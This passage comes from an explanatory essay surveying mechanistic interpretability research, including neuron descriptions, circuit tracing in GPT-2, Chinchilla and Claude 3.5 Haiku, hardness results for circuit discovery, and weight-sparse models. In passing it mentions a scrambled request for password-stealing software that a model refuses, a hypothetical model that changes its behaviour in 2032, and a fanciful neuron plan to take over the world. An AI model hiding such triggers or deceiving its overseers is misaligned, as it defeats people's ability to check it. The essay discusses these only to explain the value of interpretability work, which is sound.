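A harder test was to ablate a neuron and replace its activations with ones simulated from the description, token by token. Where the neuron was highly active, this undid 73 percent of the damage that such a replacement could repair. This is closer to what reverse engineering requires, because the description has to stand in for the neuron. But the result covers only activations above each neuron's 97th percentile or below its 3rd, where Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence.

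In the third test, a language model used the descriptions to write new text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Of the three results, this one best addresses the BERT illusion, because the descriptions worked on text outside the corpus. But it shows only that a description has captured one strong trigger for a neuron, which may have others that appear in neither the corpus nor the description.

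testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks for tests on exactly such unusual text. Among the suggestions are jailbreaks, gibberish, sequences that make models malfunction, and puzzles whose rules the model must learn from the prompt. The post also proposes a simple standard, that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. For safety, this is a fair demand. People can already guess what a model will do with an ordinary question about Colorado, and they want interpretability for the cases in which they can't.

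### Many neurons at once

Several OpenAI employees treated the essay as a historic breakthrough, and one thought it might make alignment a "normal science", but interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during the company's talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*.

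*Media Monitor* (2026) summarises the reactions that MIT Technology Review collected in October. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, which made none of the underlying problems easier. Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly. Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. All three reacted before Goodfire published its November paper, which offers much more than a hunch about single neurons but does less to address Hilton's criticisms.

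Hilton's 0.01 percent and Cammarata's 90 percent may both be reasonable, because knowing what a neuron does is only a small part of knowing how the model works. Hilton's organisation, ARC, knows what several neurons do in its 432-parameter model but can't fully explain the model.

Nanda has a similar worry about combinations. He told Hindustan Times that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active alongside a neuron for socks. The example is fanciful, but models do spread their work over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so the mechanism was still readable.

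Legible neurons also don't remove superposition from the rest of the network. Each neuron writes its own vector into the residual stream. In Qwen3-32B, 1.6 million neurons share a stream of 5,120 dimensions, about 320 per dimension, so their vectors have to overlap. A later neuron can therefore pick up interference from many earlier ones, even if each of those has a clear meaning.

Cammarata has conceded some of this. He told MIT Technology Review that some people had taken his claims too far, that he was not offering a full solution, and that it remains an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

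## Tracing circuits, and how fast the possibilities multiply

Researchers look for circuits to study how neurons and other components work together. They have traced convincing circuits in language models since 2022, but each covers a narrow behaviour. It is also hard to show that a circuit includes everything the model uses for that behaviour, or that no other circuit explains it equally well.

### From a behaviour to a circuit

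The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a behaviour, write many prompts that call for it, and pick a score for how well the model does.
2. Ablate or patch one component at a time and record how much the score changes.
3. Keep the components that matter, then look for earlier components that feed them.
4. Ablate everything else and check that the behaviour survives.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked this way on GPT-2 small, a language model with about 124 million parameters. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads. Each head picks out earlier positions in the text and copies information from them to the current one.

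The task was to finish a sentence in which one of two people gives the other something, like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". On 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name ("Mary" here) a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues scored the model by the difference between the two names' logits, the numbers that a model converts into probabilities at the end. The right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average.

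Working backwards from the output, they found three main groups of heads:

- Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has already appeared.
- S-inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it stops later heads from attending to "John".
- Name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. To test it, Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of all other heads with their averages over sentences with three different names, which have no repeated name to detect. The circuit kept 87 percent of the original score.

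The circuit also led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by ruling out a repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues added sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23 percent of the time, up from less than 1 percent. An extra mention of "John" did not increase the error rate.

All this concerns only the attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running and did not explain them, although the model fails at the task when the MLPs after the first layer are removed.

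### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name mover heads at once, the circuit's score fell by only 5 percent. They had expected the circuit to fail, but other heads took over the copying. They identified eight of these backup heads. Before the ablation, four had closely resembled name movers and the other four had behaved differently.

Researchers call this self-repair. Wang and colleagues suspected that it came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. Self-repair makes step 2 of the procedure unreliable. If ablating a component barely changes the score, the component may be irrelevant, or it may do essential work that another component can take over.

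A stricter test is to remove the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, then compare their performance. If the model performs much better, the circuit is missing something. But 26 heads have 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could not try them all. The circuit passed when they removed heads at random or a whole group at a time. When they searched for subsets that would expose a difference, the two scores differed by as much as 3.09, almost the size of the original score.

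They also tried a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that push against the right answer. With everything else ablated, it came within 0.1 of the full model's score, while the 26-head circuit fell short by 0.46. But removing heads at random was enough to show that the simpler circuit was incomplete. The less complete of two explanations can therefore have the higher faithfulness score.

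### A circuit in a model 500 times larger

In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers used similar methods to study how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions (Lieberum, Rahtz et al., *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*). Chinchilla chose the right letter 68 percent of the time, while a version with 7 billion parameters did so 26 percent of the time, about as good as guessing. The researchers tried to explain only how Chinchilla gets from the right answer to its letter, not how it knows the answer.

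Lieberum and colleagues found 45 components, 32 attention heads and 13 MLPs, that accounted for 80 percent of the direct effect on the right letter's score. Patching all 45 from one prompt into another carried over most of the model's performance. Some of the heads attended to the letter of the right answer and copied it to the output. The researchers could compress the information these heads used to find the letter into three dimensions without losing performance.

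They guessed that the three dimensions encoded an item's place in a list, such as "second item". If so, the explanation should hold when the format changes. It still worked when they changed the punctuation or removed the introduction to the question. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4 as labels, Chinchilla itself did badly and the heads seemed to play no part. The heads apparently combine a general idea of list position with something specific to the letters A to D.

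Lieberum and colleagues tried to summarise the heads in a few lines of code, but names such as "item number" were only roughly right. They thought a more exact account would probably have to be expressed in linear algebra. They also suspected that backup components had distorted some of their measurements.

The tools worked on a large model, but the explanation was less general than it first appeared. The study did not identify most of the earlier parts of the circuit, and Lieberum and colleagues found the work so labour-intensive that they said future research should focus on automating it.

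### Attribution graphs

Anthropic automated much of the tracing in 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that lead from one prompt to one output token. The method uses features instead of whole attention heads and MLPs.

The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It predicts what the model's MLPs will add to the residual stream, rather than reproducing the activations it reads. Each feature can contribute to the predictions for its own layer and every later one. Putting the transcoder in place of the MLPs gives a replacement model.

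For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original 50 percent of the time. The test left out tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with more than 80 percent confidence, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text. Still, a replacement that disagrees with the original on half of the less obvious tokens is a poor substitute.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement model separately for each prompt. They add back the transcoder's error at every layer and position, and copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how strongly each position draws on earlier ones. The outputs now match exactly, but the added errors make up for what the transcoders miss without explaining it.

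The graph's nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs. The strength of an edge from one feature to another is the first feature's activation times a weight. If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 onto a "Texas" feature, the edge has a strength of 2. If other features contribute 0.3 and an error node contributes 0.7, the total input to "Texas" is 3, and almost a quarter of it comes from a source that nobody can interpret.

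Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a program prunes the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues compared four levels of pruning on an example where the model completes an acronym. The last column of the table shows how much of the important nodes' input came from features and tokens that were still in the graph.

| Pruning | Nodes left | Input accounted for |
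|---|---|---|
| Lightest | 236 | 87% |
| Light | 137 | 83% |
| Default | 55 | 70% |
| Heaviest | 27 | 58% |

A person then looks at examples of text that activate each remaining feature, gives the features labels, and groups those that do similar jobs.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. One prompt, Amodei's example, asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model could have memorised the connection between Dallas and Austin, or worked out the state first.

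The graph contains both routes. The longer one goes through "Texas", as Amodei described. It also includes "say a capital" features, which make the model name a capital city when "capital" features activate them. The shorter one leads more directly from Dallas to Austin.

Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing features in the original:

| Change | Result |
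|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens, and "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model gives an answer that isn't a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The last test took the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland and used them in the Dallas prompt, and the model gave the capital of California. A memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce that answer, so the result is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step.

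### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published only successes, and said that even these captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic reported that understanding the circuits took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of tens of words. If each prompt takes three hours and a researcher works 2,000 hours a year, that researcher could study about 670 prompts in a year and gain satisfying insight into about 170 of them.

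The method consistently fails to explain why the model attends to one word instead of another, because it copies the attention patterns. In Ameisen and colleagues' example, a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph shows the model picking up "B" from the right option, but not how the model identified that option as right. Lieberum and colleagues had traced more of the attention in this kind of task by hand two years earlier.

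In another example, a user asks for password-stealing software, scrambling the spelling of the request, and the model refuses. Nearly all of the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so nobody can trace what triggered the refusal. The transcoder probably does badly here because the text is unlike its training data. Jailbreaks are often unlike the training data too, and they are among the prompts that safety researchers most want to understand.

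Graphs for different prompts are also hard to combine. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active in all of them, but each feature was active in only some. An explanation of why the model outputs "during" in one sentence may therefore not apply to another.

When researchers ablated features in the original model, the effects on other features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graphs' predictions, which makes the graphs useful for generating hypotheses. But the predictions were much less accurate for effects many layers later, because errors build up from layer to layer. In the case studies, researchers also changed whole groups of features and chose the layers where the change had the greatest effect, which tests the direction of an effect better than its size.

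Researchers outside Anthropic can now use the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for open-weights models, and *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) reports testing the software on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Other researchers, such as Tigges and colleagues, avoid the replacement model by tracing connections between a model's own neurons.

### Counting the possible circuits

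A researcher can include or leave out each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, so there are 2¹⁴⁴ possible subsets, or about 2 × 10⁴³. A computer that tested a billion subsets a second would need about 7 × 10²⁶ years to try them all. As models get larger, the number of subsets grows much faster than the number of components or edges between them.

| Components | How many | Pairs in different layers | Subsets |
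|---|---|---|---|
| Heads in GPT-2 small | 144 | 9,504 | 2 × 10⁴³ |
| Heads in Chinchilla 70B | 5,120 | 13 million | about 10¹⁵⁴¹ |
| Neurons in Qwen3-32B | 1.6 million | 1.3 trillion | a number with nearly 500,000 digits |

The table treats each component as a single unit for the whole text. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) points out that existing automated methods make the same simplification, although a head may matter at one position and not at another. A duplicate token head, for example, acts at the second "John". For a sentence of 16 tokens, GPT-2 small has 2,304 combinations of head and position, and the number of possible subsets of these combinations has 694 digits.

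These numbers alone don't show that circuits are hard to find. A pack of cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, far more than GPT-2 small has subsets of heads, yet anyone can sort one in a few minutes. Similarly, Wang and colleagues followed the flow of information backwards and tested heads one at a time instead of searching blindly.

Exhaustive search is possible when a circuit is small enough. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) returned to the Mary and John task and looked for the smallest set of heads that would be sufficient when patched at the last position. No single head scored above 0.073 and no pair above 0.466, against a threshold of 0.9, but three of the S-inhibition heads together passed. There are only 144 single heads and 10,296 pairs, and the search covered them all, so three is certainly the minimum. This doesn't contradict the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues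 found, because patching leaves the rest of the model running, including the heads that copy the name.

Exhaustive search quickly becomes infeasible for larger circuits. There are about 3 × 10²⁸ ways to choose 26 heads from 144. The important question is whether some cleverer method can always avoid the search, just as you can sort a deck of cards without trying every possible order.

### When several circuits fit

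A small invented network shows why removing components one at a time can mislead. It reports whether exactly one of two switches, a and b, is on. Each switch counts as 1 when on and 0 when off, and the network has four neurons:

- h₁ = ReLU(a − b)
- h₂ = ReLU(b − a)
- h₃ = ReLU(a + b)
- h₄ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

The network answers yes if h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 2h₄ is greater than 0.5.

| a, b | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | h₁ + h₂ | h₃ − 2h₄ | Total | Answer |
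|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

The first two neurons, h₁ and h₂, can together always give the right answer without the others, by checking whether the switches differ. So can the last two, h₃ and h₄, by counting the switches that are on and cancelling the count if it is two. Suppose a researcher goes through the neurons one at a time and deletes each one the remaining network doesn't need. Starting with h₁ leaves h₃ and h₄. Starting with h₃ and then h₄ leaves h₁ and h₂. Both circuits are perfectly faithful, but they use different neurons and different algorithms.

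Ablating each neuron separately works no better. Only removing h₄ changes any answer, but h₄ can't do the task alone, and the network can do the task without it if h₃ is also removed.

Researchers call this problem non-identifiability, meaning that the evidence doesn't single out one explanation. Part of the problem disappears if the aim is to explain everything the network computes. This network uses both algorithms, so each small circuit is just half of the complete explanation. But to find the second half, researchers have to test combinations of neurons, and the number of combinations grows quickly.

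In real models, different methods can also suggest different mechanisms for the same behaviour. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small and examined how the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier researchers had found neurons that favour years later than the starting year. Some of Goodfire's features favoured large numbers whatever the starting year, so they could promote 62 even after 90. The two accounts may describe parts of one mechanism, or the transcoder may imitate the model using a different mechanism.

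Different models may also do the same task in different ways. *Same behavior, different mechanism* examined five versions of GPT-2 small that shared a training recipe but started from different random numbers. At a threshold of 0.95, two heads were enough in some versions and three in others. The original GPT-2 small needed four, at least among the candidate heads tested.

### What is provably hard

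Computational complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size, and it can be used to determine whether some method can always avoid the search. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) answered this question for many kinds of circuit search in MLPs, with single neurons as the components. Transformers contain MLPs, so the results also bear on neuron-by-neuron searches in language models.

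Many of these searches are NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case quickly unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. In the table, a circuit is sufficient if it produces the network's output when all other neurons are set to zero.

| Task | For given inputs | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit below a given size | NP-hard | NP-hard, and probably harder still |
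| Find a small set of neurons whose ablation changes the output | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Find a small set of neurons to patch that produces a chosen output | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Find a small set of neurons that overlaps every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Find a sufficient circuit of any size and one neuron it can't do without | Tractable | Unknown |
| Find neurons that respond to one set of examples and not to another | Tractable | Unknown |

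The problem generally stays hard even if the network is shallow, the circuit is small, or an approximate answer is acceptable. For example, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee finding a sufficient circuit that is at most a fixed number of neurons larger than the smallest one.

A researcher worried about self-repair would want to know whether a behaviour survives the loss of any few neurons from a given group. This question is also intractable in general, but it becomes manageable for given inputs if the group is small.

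The tractable circuit search in the fifth row is easy because it only has to find a working circuit with one neuron that the circuit certainly needs. If a computer removes neurons in a fixed order, some removal must break the network, since the full network gives the right output and the empty one normally doesn't. The computer can find such a removal by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 21 tests for 1.6 million neurons. The circuit that remains just before that removal works and needs the next neuron, but a million others in it may be useless.

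Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed record of automated circuit discovery. A common method tests components one by one and removes those whose removal hardly changes the behaviour. They argue that this method is well suited to finding circuits of this weaker kind, which can contain unnecessary parts and fail on new inputs.

### Replies to the hardness results

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. It means that every fast method fails on some networks, and those networks may be very unlike the ones that training produces.

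Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but say the evidence so far is against it. The evidence is mostly that current methods give inconsistent results, which could be because the methods are poor. Nobody has proved whether circuit search in trained networks is easy or hard.

Problems that are hard in the worst case may still be manageable in practice. Adolfi and colleagues proved that several circuit searches limited to given inputs can be translated into satisfiability, an NP-complete problem that existing solvers often handle well. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees. But as far as anyone knows, the search for a small circuit that is sufficient for every possible input can't be translated efficiently this way, and Olah's hope of showing that a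 model will never lie depends on claims about every possible input.

The reply with the most practical importance is that researchers don't need to test subsets at all. They can estimate the effect of patching each component from its gradient, which measures how fast the score changes when the activation changes slightly:

estimated effect ≈ (new activation − old activation) × gradient

One backward pass gives the gradients for every component. Researchers can extend the calculation to edges, and the work grows roughly with the number of edges. For GPT-2 small's heads, that means thousands of small calculations instead of 10⁴³ tests. Attribution graphs rely on related calculations, which is why a computer can draw one for a model with millions of features.

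The estimate assumes that the score changes in a straight line and that each edge acts separately. Both assumptions fail in the network with two switches. When only switch a is on, the total is 2, and a slight change to any neuron leaves the answer at yes. Every gradient of the answer is therefore zero, and the method finds no circuit, although the network contains two. The scores researchers use for language models change more smoothly, so the estimates are usually more informative, but they can still miss interactions such as self-repair.

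Researchers can check a circuit found this way by ablating everything else. If the model still produces the behaviour, the circuit is sufficient on the prompts they tried. They still don't know whether the model has a second mechanism for the same behaviour, or whether it uses a different one on other prompts. In Hilton's example of a model that changes its behaviour in 2032, a circuit traced on today's prompts could pass every test yet contain none of the parts responsible for the change.

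## Training models whose circuits are simpler

Circuits in ordinary language models are hard to trace partly because each neuron has connections to thousands of others. Researchers can instead train a new model that has few connections from the start. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes small models trained this way to write Python code. The models need far too much compute to compete with ordinary ones, but some of their circuits are small enough to draw in full on a whiteboard.

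### Forcing most weights to zero

The design is close to GPT-2's. After every training step, a program keeps the weights with the largest magnitudes in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can return if a later step makes it large enough. All the weights are in use at first, and the share allowed to stay nonzero falls steadily over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end.

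Zeroing most of a model's weights leaves each neuron with a few dozen connections at most, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025). This discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons. An SAE limits how many features are active at once, but each feature can still influence any number of others. Leo Gao explains in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that zeroing weights is a simple way to ensure that the connections are sparse too, with no interference between them.

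To find circuits, the team wrote 20 simple tasks, each with a choice between two next tokens. They gave every node in the model an on/off switch. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point at which a layer reads or writes one coordinate of the residual stream. Switching a node off fixes it at its average activation over the training text. With the weights fixed, an optimiser then adjusted the switches to find the smallest set of nodes that could reach a loss of 0.15 on each task, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the right token.

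### Closing a quotation mark

A Python string that opens with a double quotation mark must close with one, and the same goes for single marks. The model's circuit for this has 12 nodes joined by 9 edges, each of which is one nonzero weight. It works in four steps:

1. The token that opens the string, a bracket followed by a quotation mark, enters the residual stream.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP read it. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects quotes. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
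3. A head in a later attention layer looks for the quote. It multiplies a constant at the end of the text (the query) by the detector's signal at each position (the key), and pays most attention where the product is largest.
4. The head copies the type signal from there to the end of the text. A positive number favours a double mark and a negative number a single one.

The table shows steps 3 and 4 for `print("hello there`, with invented numbers. Each share of attention is proportional to e raised to the power of its score.

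| Token | Score (query × key) | Share of attention | Type signal | Copied to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `print` | 0 | 1.7% | 0 | 0 |
| `("` | 4 | 94.8% | 1 | 0.95 |
| `hello` | 0 | 1.7% | 0 | 0 |
| `there` | 0 | 1.7% | 0 | 0 |

With a single mark, the type signal would be −1 and the total −0.95.

Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of the three circuits they examined by hand. Even in this circuit, which uses only 9 edges, the main components have 41 edges to the rest of the network. Only some of the circuit's nodes have the same meaning across all the training text.

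Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. The researchers predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one. It did, even with the whole network running, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is better evidence than a diagram of the circuit, because the researchers used their explanation to predict errors on inputs outside the original task.

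### Smaller circuits at a high price

On average across the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same loss on general code. Ablating only a circuit's few nodes severely damaged performance on the task.

For a model of fixed size, zeroing more weights makes the circuits simpler and the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both the circuits and the predictions, because training can choose from more possible connections and each neuron has fewer nonzero ones. But the team could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and Barez and colleagues still describe this as a challenge in their November 2026 review.

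Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. If that ratio held at the frontier, a training run that normally takes three months would take 25 to 250 years on the same chips. Hardware is part of the problem. An H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second when it multiplies solid blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on the other circuits that scattered weights have to use. Gao and colleagues see room for improvement, but consider it infeasible to train an interpretable frontier model this way.

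Limiting the active neurons instead of the weights may take less compute. *Sparse Transformer* describes a model that writes children's stories and in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP can be active for any token. Given a description of one of these neurons, a language model could tell which passages activated it 87 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss and 50 percent for guessing.

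Researchers can also test other tools on a model like this, because its real units are known. An SAE trained on one of its layers, with the right number of latents, recovered the neurons' output directions with an average similarity of only 0.47, where 1 is a perfect match. A transcoder scored 0.71.

### Circuits the model may not use

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the OpenAI experiment with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits, although the advantage was weaker on one of the three tasks. Drori then checked whether the full models used the circuits found by pruning.

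One check used a nonsense task in which the circuit had to predict "is" after a sentence opening about a man and "when" after one about a woman. No model would learn this from stories, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time. The sensible version, predicting "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. With enough nodes to choose from, pruning can apparently assemble a mechanism the model doesn't have.

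Another check used a simplified version of the Mary and John task, in which the right pronoun refers to the first of two people. Drori pruned the model on sentences about one man and one woman, so a circuit could get the right answer by using only the second name and choosing the opposite pronoun. The full model wasn't relying on this shortcut, because it was also right 81 percent of the time when both people had the same gender. But many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that almost always failed on same-gender sentences.

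Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. The replication also set removed nodes to zero, whereas OpenAI set them to their average values. Drori suspects that using averages gives more faithful circuits, but those circuits would need around 100 nodes just to match a pronoun to a name.

### Testing single weights on all kinds of text

A circuit covers one task, but a weight in it may do something else on other text. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) therefore tested weights one at a time on text like the models' training data.

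They set a weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is `import` or `from`". Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 100 units. If a rule is good, restoring the weight only where the rule applies should undo most of that increase, and restoring it only elsewhere should undo very little. If the first restoration undoes 90 units and the second undoes 10, the rule scores 90 percent. To pass, a rule had to score at least 75 percent and apply to at most half of all tokens, which excluded rules that are true almost everywhere.

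| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed on new text | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37% | 35% | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21% | 17% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13% | 9% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12% | 5% | 0.4% |

Sparse models have the clearest advantage in the strictest column, but that column also shows that about 85 percent of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's model have no reliable rule. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that most of the model's parameters are zero and so need no explanation, but those parameters also contribute nothing to the model's computation.

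The rules mostly concern one or two neighbouring tokens, so they may fail for some weights because those weights' roles are too abstract. Even a successful rule explains only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

### Bridges to an ordinary model

Sparse models would be more useful if they could explain the ordinary dense models people already have. Gao and colleagues tried this by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a "bridge" before each attention and MLP layer. Each bridge converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. Training rewards accurate conversion and requires the combined system to give the dense model's answers when a computation starts in one model and crosses to the other partway through.

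The team tested bridges on a four-layer dense model. They gave it a string that opened with a double quote, found the channel for quote type in the sparse model, and calculated how that channel would change for a single quote. When they sent this change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect in the expected direction.

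These results show that a channel in the sparse model can correspond to something the dense model uses, but not that the dense model uses the same circuit. A bridge is also a kind of SAE, so it may lose information when translating between the two models. The researchers suggest saving computing power by bridging a large model only on a narrow, important subject such as deception.

Making an existing model sparse can change the circuits researchers want to understand. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that thins out GPT-2's attention connections. The resulting circuits shared only about 40 to 50 percent of their structure with the original ones, so they are a poor guide to how the original model works.

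### Splitting up the weights of a finished model

Parameter decomposition leaves the model unchanged and tries to split each of its weight matrices into many simple matrices. Each simple matrix reads one direction in the incoming activations and writes one direction to the output. Together they should add up to the original matrix, and only a few should be needed for any given token.

The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), needed as much memory for each component as for the whole network, which confined it to toy models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a method (SPD) that needed less memory and worked on slightly larger models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposed a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, apart from the matrices that convert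 tokens to vectors and back.

Their method, VPD, has a stricter test for which pieces are unnecessary. Suppose one piece adds 5 to the score for a word and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so neither would seem to matter in an ordinary ablation, but removing just one shifts the score by 5. VPD therefore trains an adversary to look for the most damaging way to remove supposedly unnecessary pieces, fully or partly. A commenter on Drori's post who works on parameter decomposition recommends the same remedy for misleading circuits.

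VPD found about 10,000 pieces in use, an average of 205 of which mattered for each token. Some of the 10,000 are parts of attention that span several heads, which SAEs and transcoders have struggled to separate. With only the pieces that mattered for each token switched on, the model predicted text as well as the original had after 8 to 12 percent of its training. The figure for GPT-4 with an SAE in a single layer is similar, but VPD decomposed every layer, although of a tiny model.

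If the adversary searches for long enough, it can still wreck the model's output by damaging some of the pieces that VPD counts as unnecessary. The difference between the damaged model's predictions and the original's was 0.8 after 20 steps and 40 after 320, on a scale where 0 means identical. Bushnaq and colleagues also haven't explained how the pieces combine inside the MLPs' neurons. In a forum post announcing the paper, they nevertheless call the approach "more-or-less ready" for models people care about.

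Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, describe a method that needs less training. They approximate each weight matrix by the product of two sparse ones. Doing this to all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small gave a loss of 3.90, which fell to 3.44 after they retrained the remaining weights. A model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45, but used about 140 times as much text. However, the sparse matrices still have about a third as many nonzero weights as the dense ones, far more than in OpenAI's sparsest models, and retraining may change the mechanisms that the method is supposed to expose. On larger models, up to Qwen3.5-27B, Yan and colleagues replaced only one matrix at a time.

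### An interpretable GPT-1

Gao thinks this kind of research has unusually good measures of progress, even though every method scores zero on the strictest ones. He compares it with research on AI capabilities, which has advanced quickly without an agreed definition of human-level AI. Researchers can move to stricter tests as their methods improve, and replace tests that turn out to be flawed. But he thinks nobody wants to publish a circuit that passes a harder test if it looks no more impressive than an older one that passed an easier test. He wants the field to reward rigour more.

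Causal scrubbing is one strict test. If researchers claim that a node is irrelevant, they must be able to replace its activation with any value it takes on ordinary text. If they claim that two activations mean the same thing, they must be able to swap them. Gao and colleagues admit that their circuits don't fully pass. If every method fails a test, researchers can't use it to tell which method is closest, but weaker measures can be misleading, as Drori's nonsense circuit shows for circuit size. The single-weight test is more promising because it covers varied text and still gives scores between zero and 100 percent.

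As evidence of progress, Gao points out that the circuit for the Mary and John task has 26 whole attention heads, while his team explains behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels. He concedes that the comparison is awkward, since his team trained its models to be simple. He thinks that with better measures, researchers could build an interpretable GPT-1, the 2018 model with about 117 million parameters. Studying it might reveal patterns that recur in larger models and make an interpretable GPT-2 easier to build. When he announced the sparse models in November 2025, he hoped to eventually interpret a model as capable as GPT-3, which might help researchers develop a general theory of cognition.

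GPT-3 dates from 2020, so even complete success would leave researchers many years behind the frontier. They would also have to show that what they learned carries over to models with abilities GPT-3 lacked. Sparse and ordinary models make the same bracket-counting mistake, which is encouraging, but counting brackets is a very simple skill.

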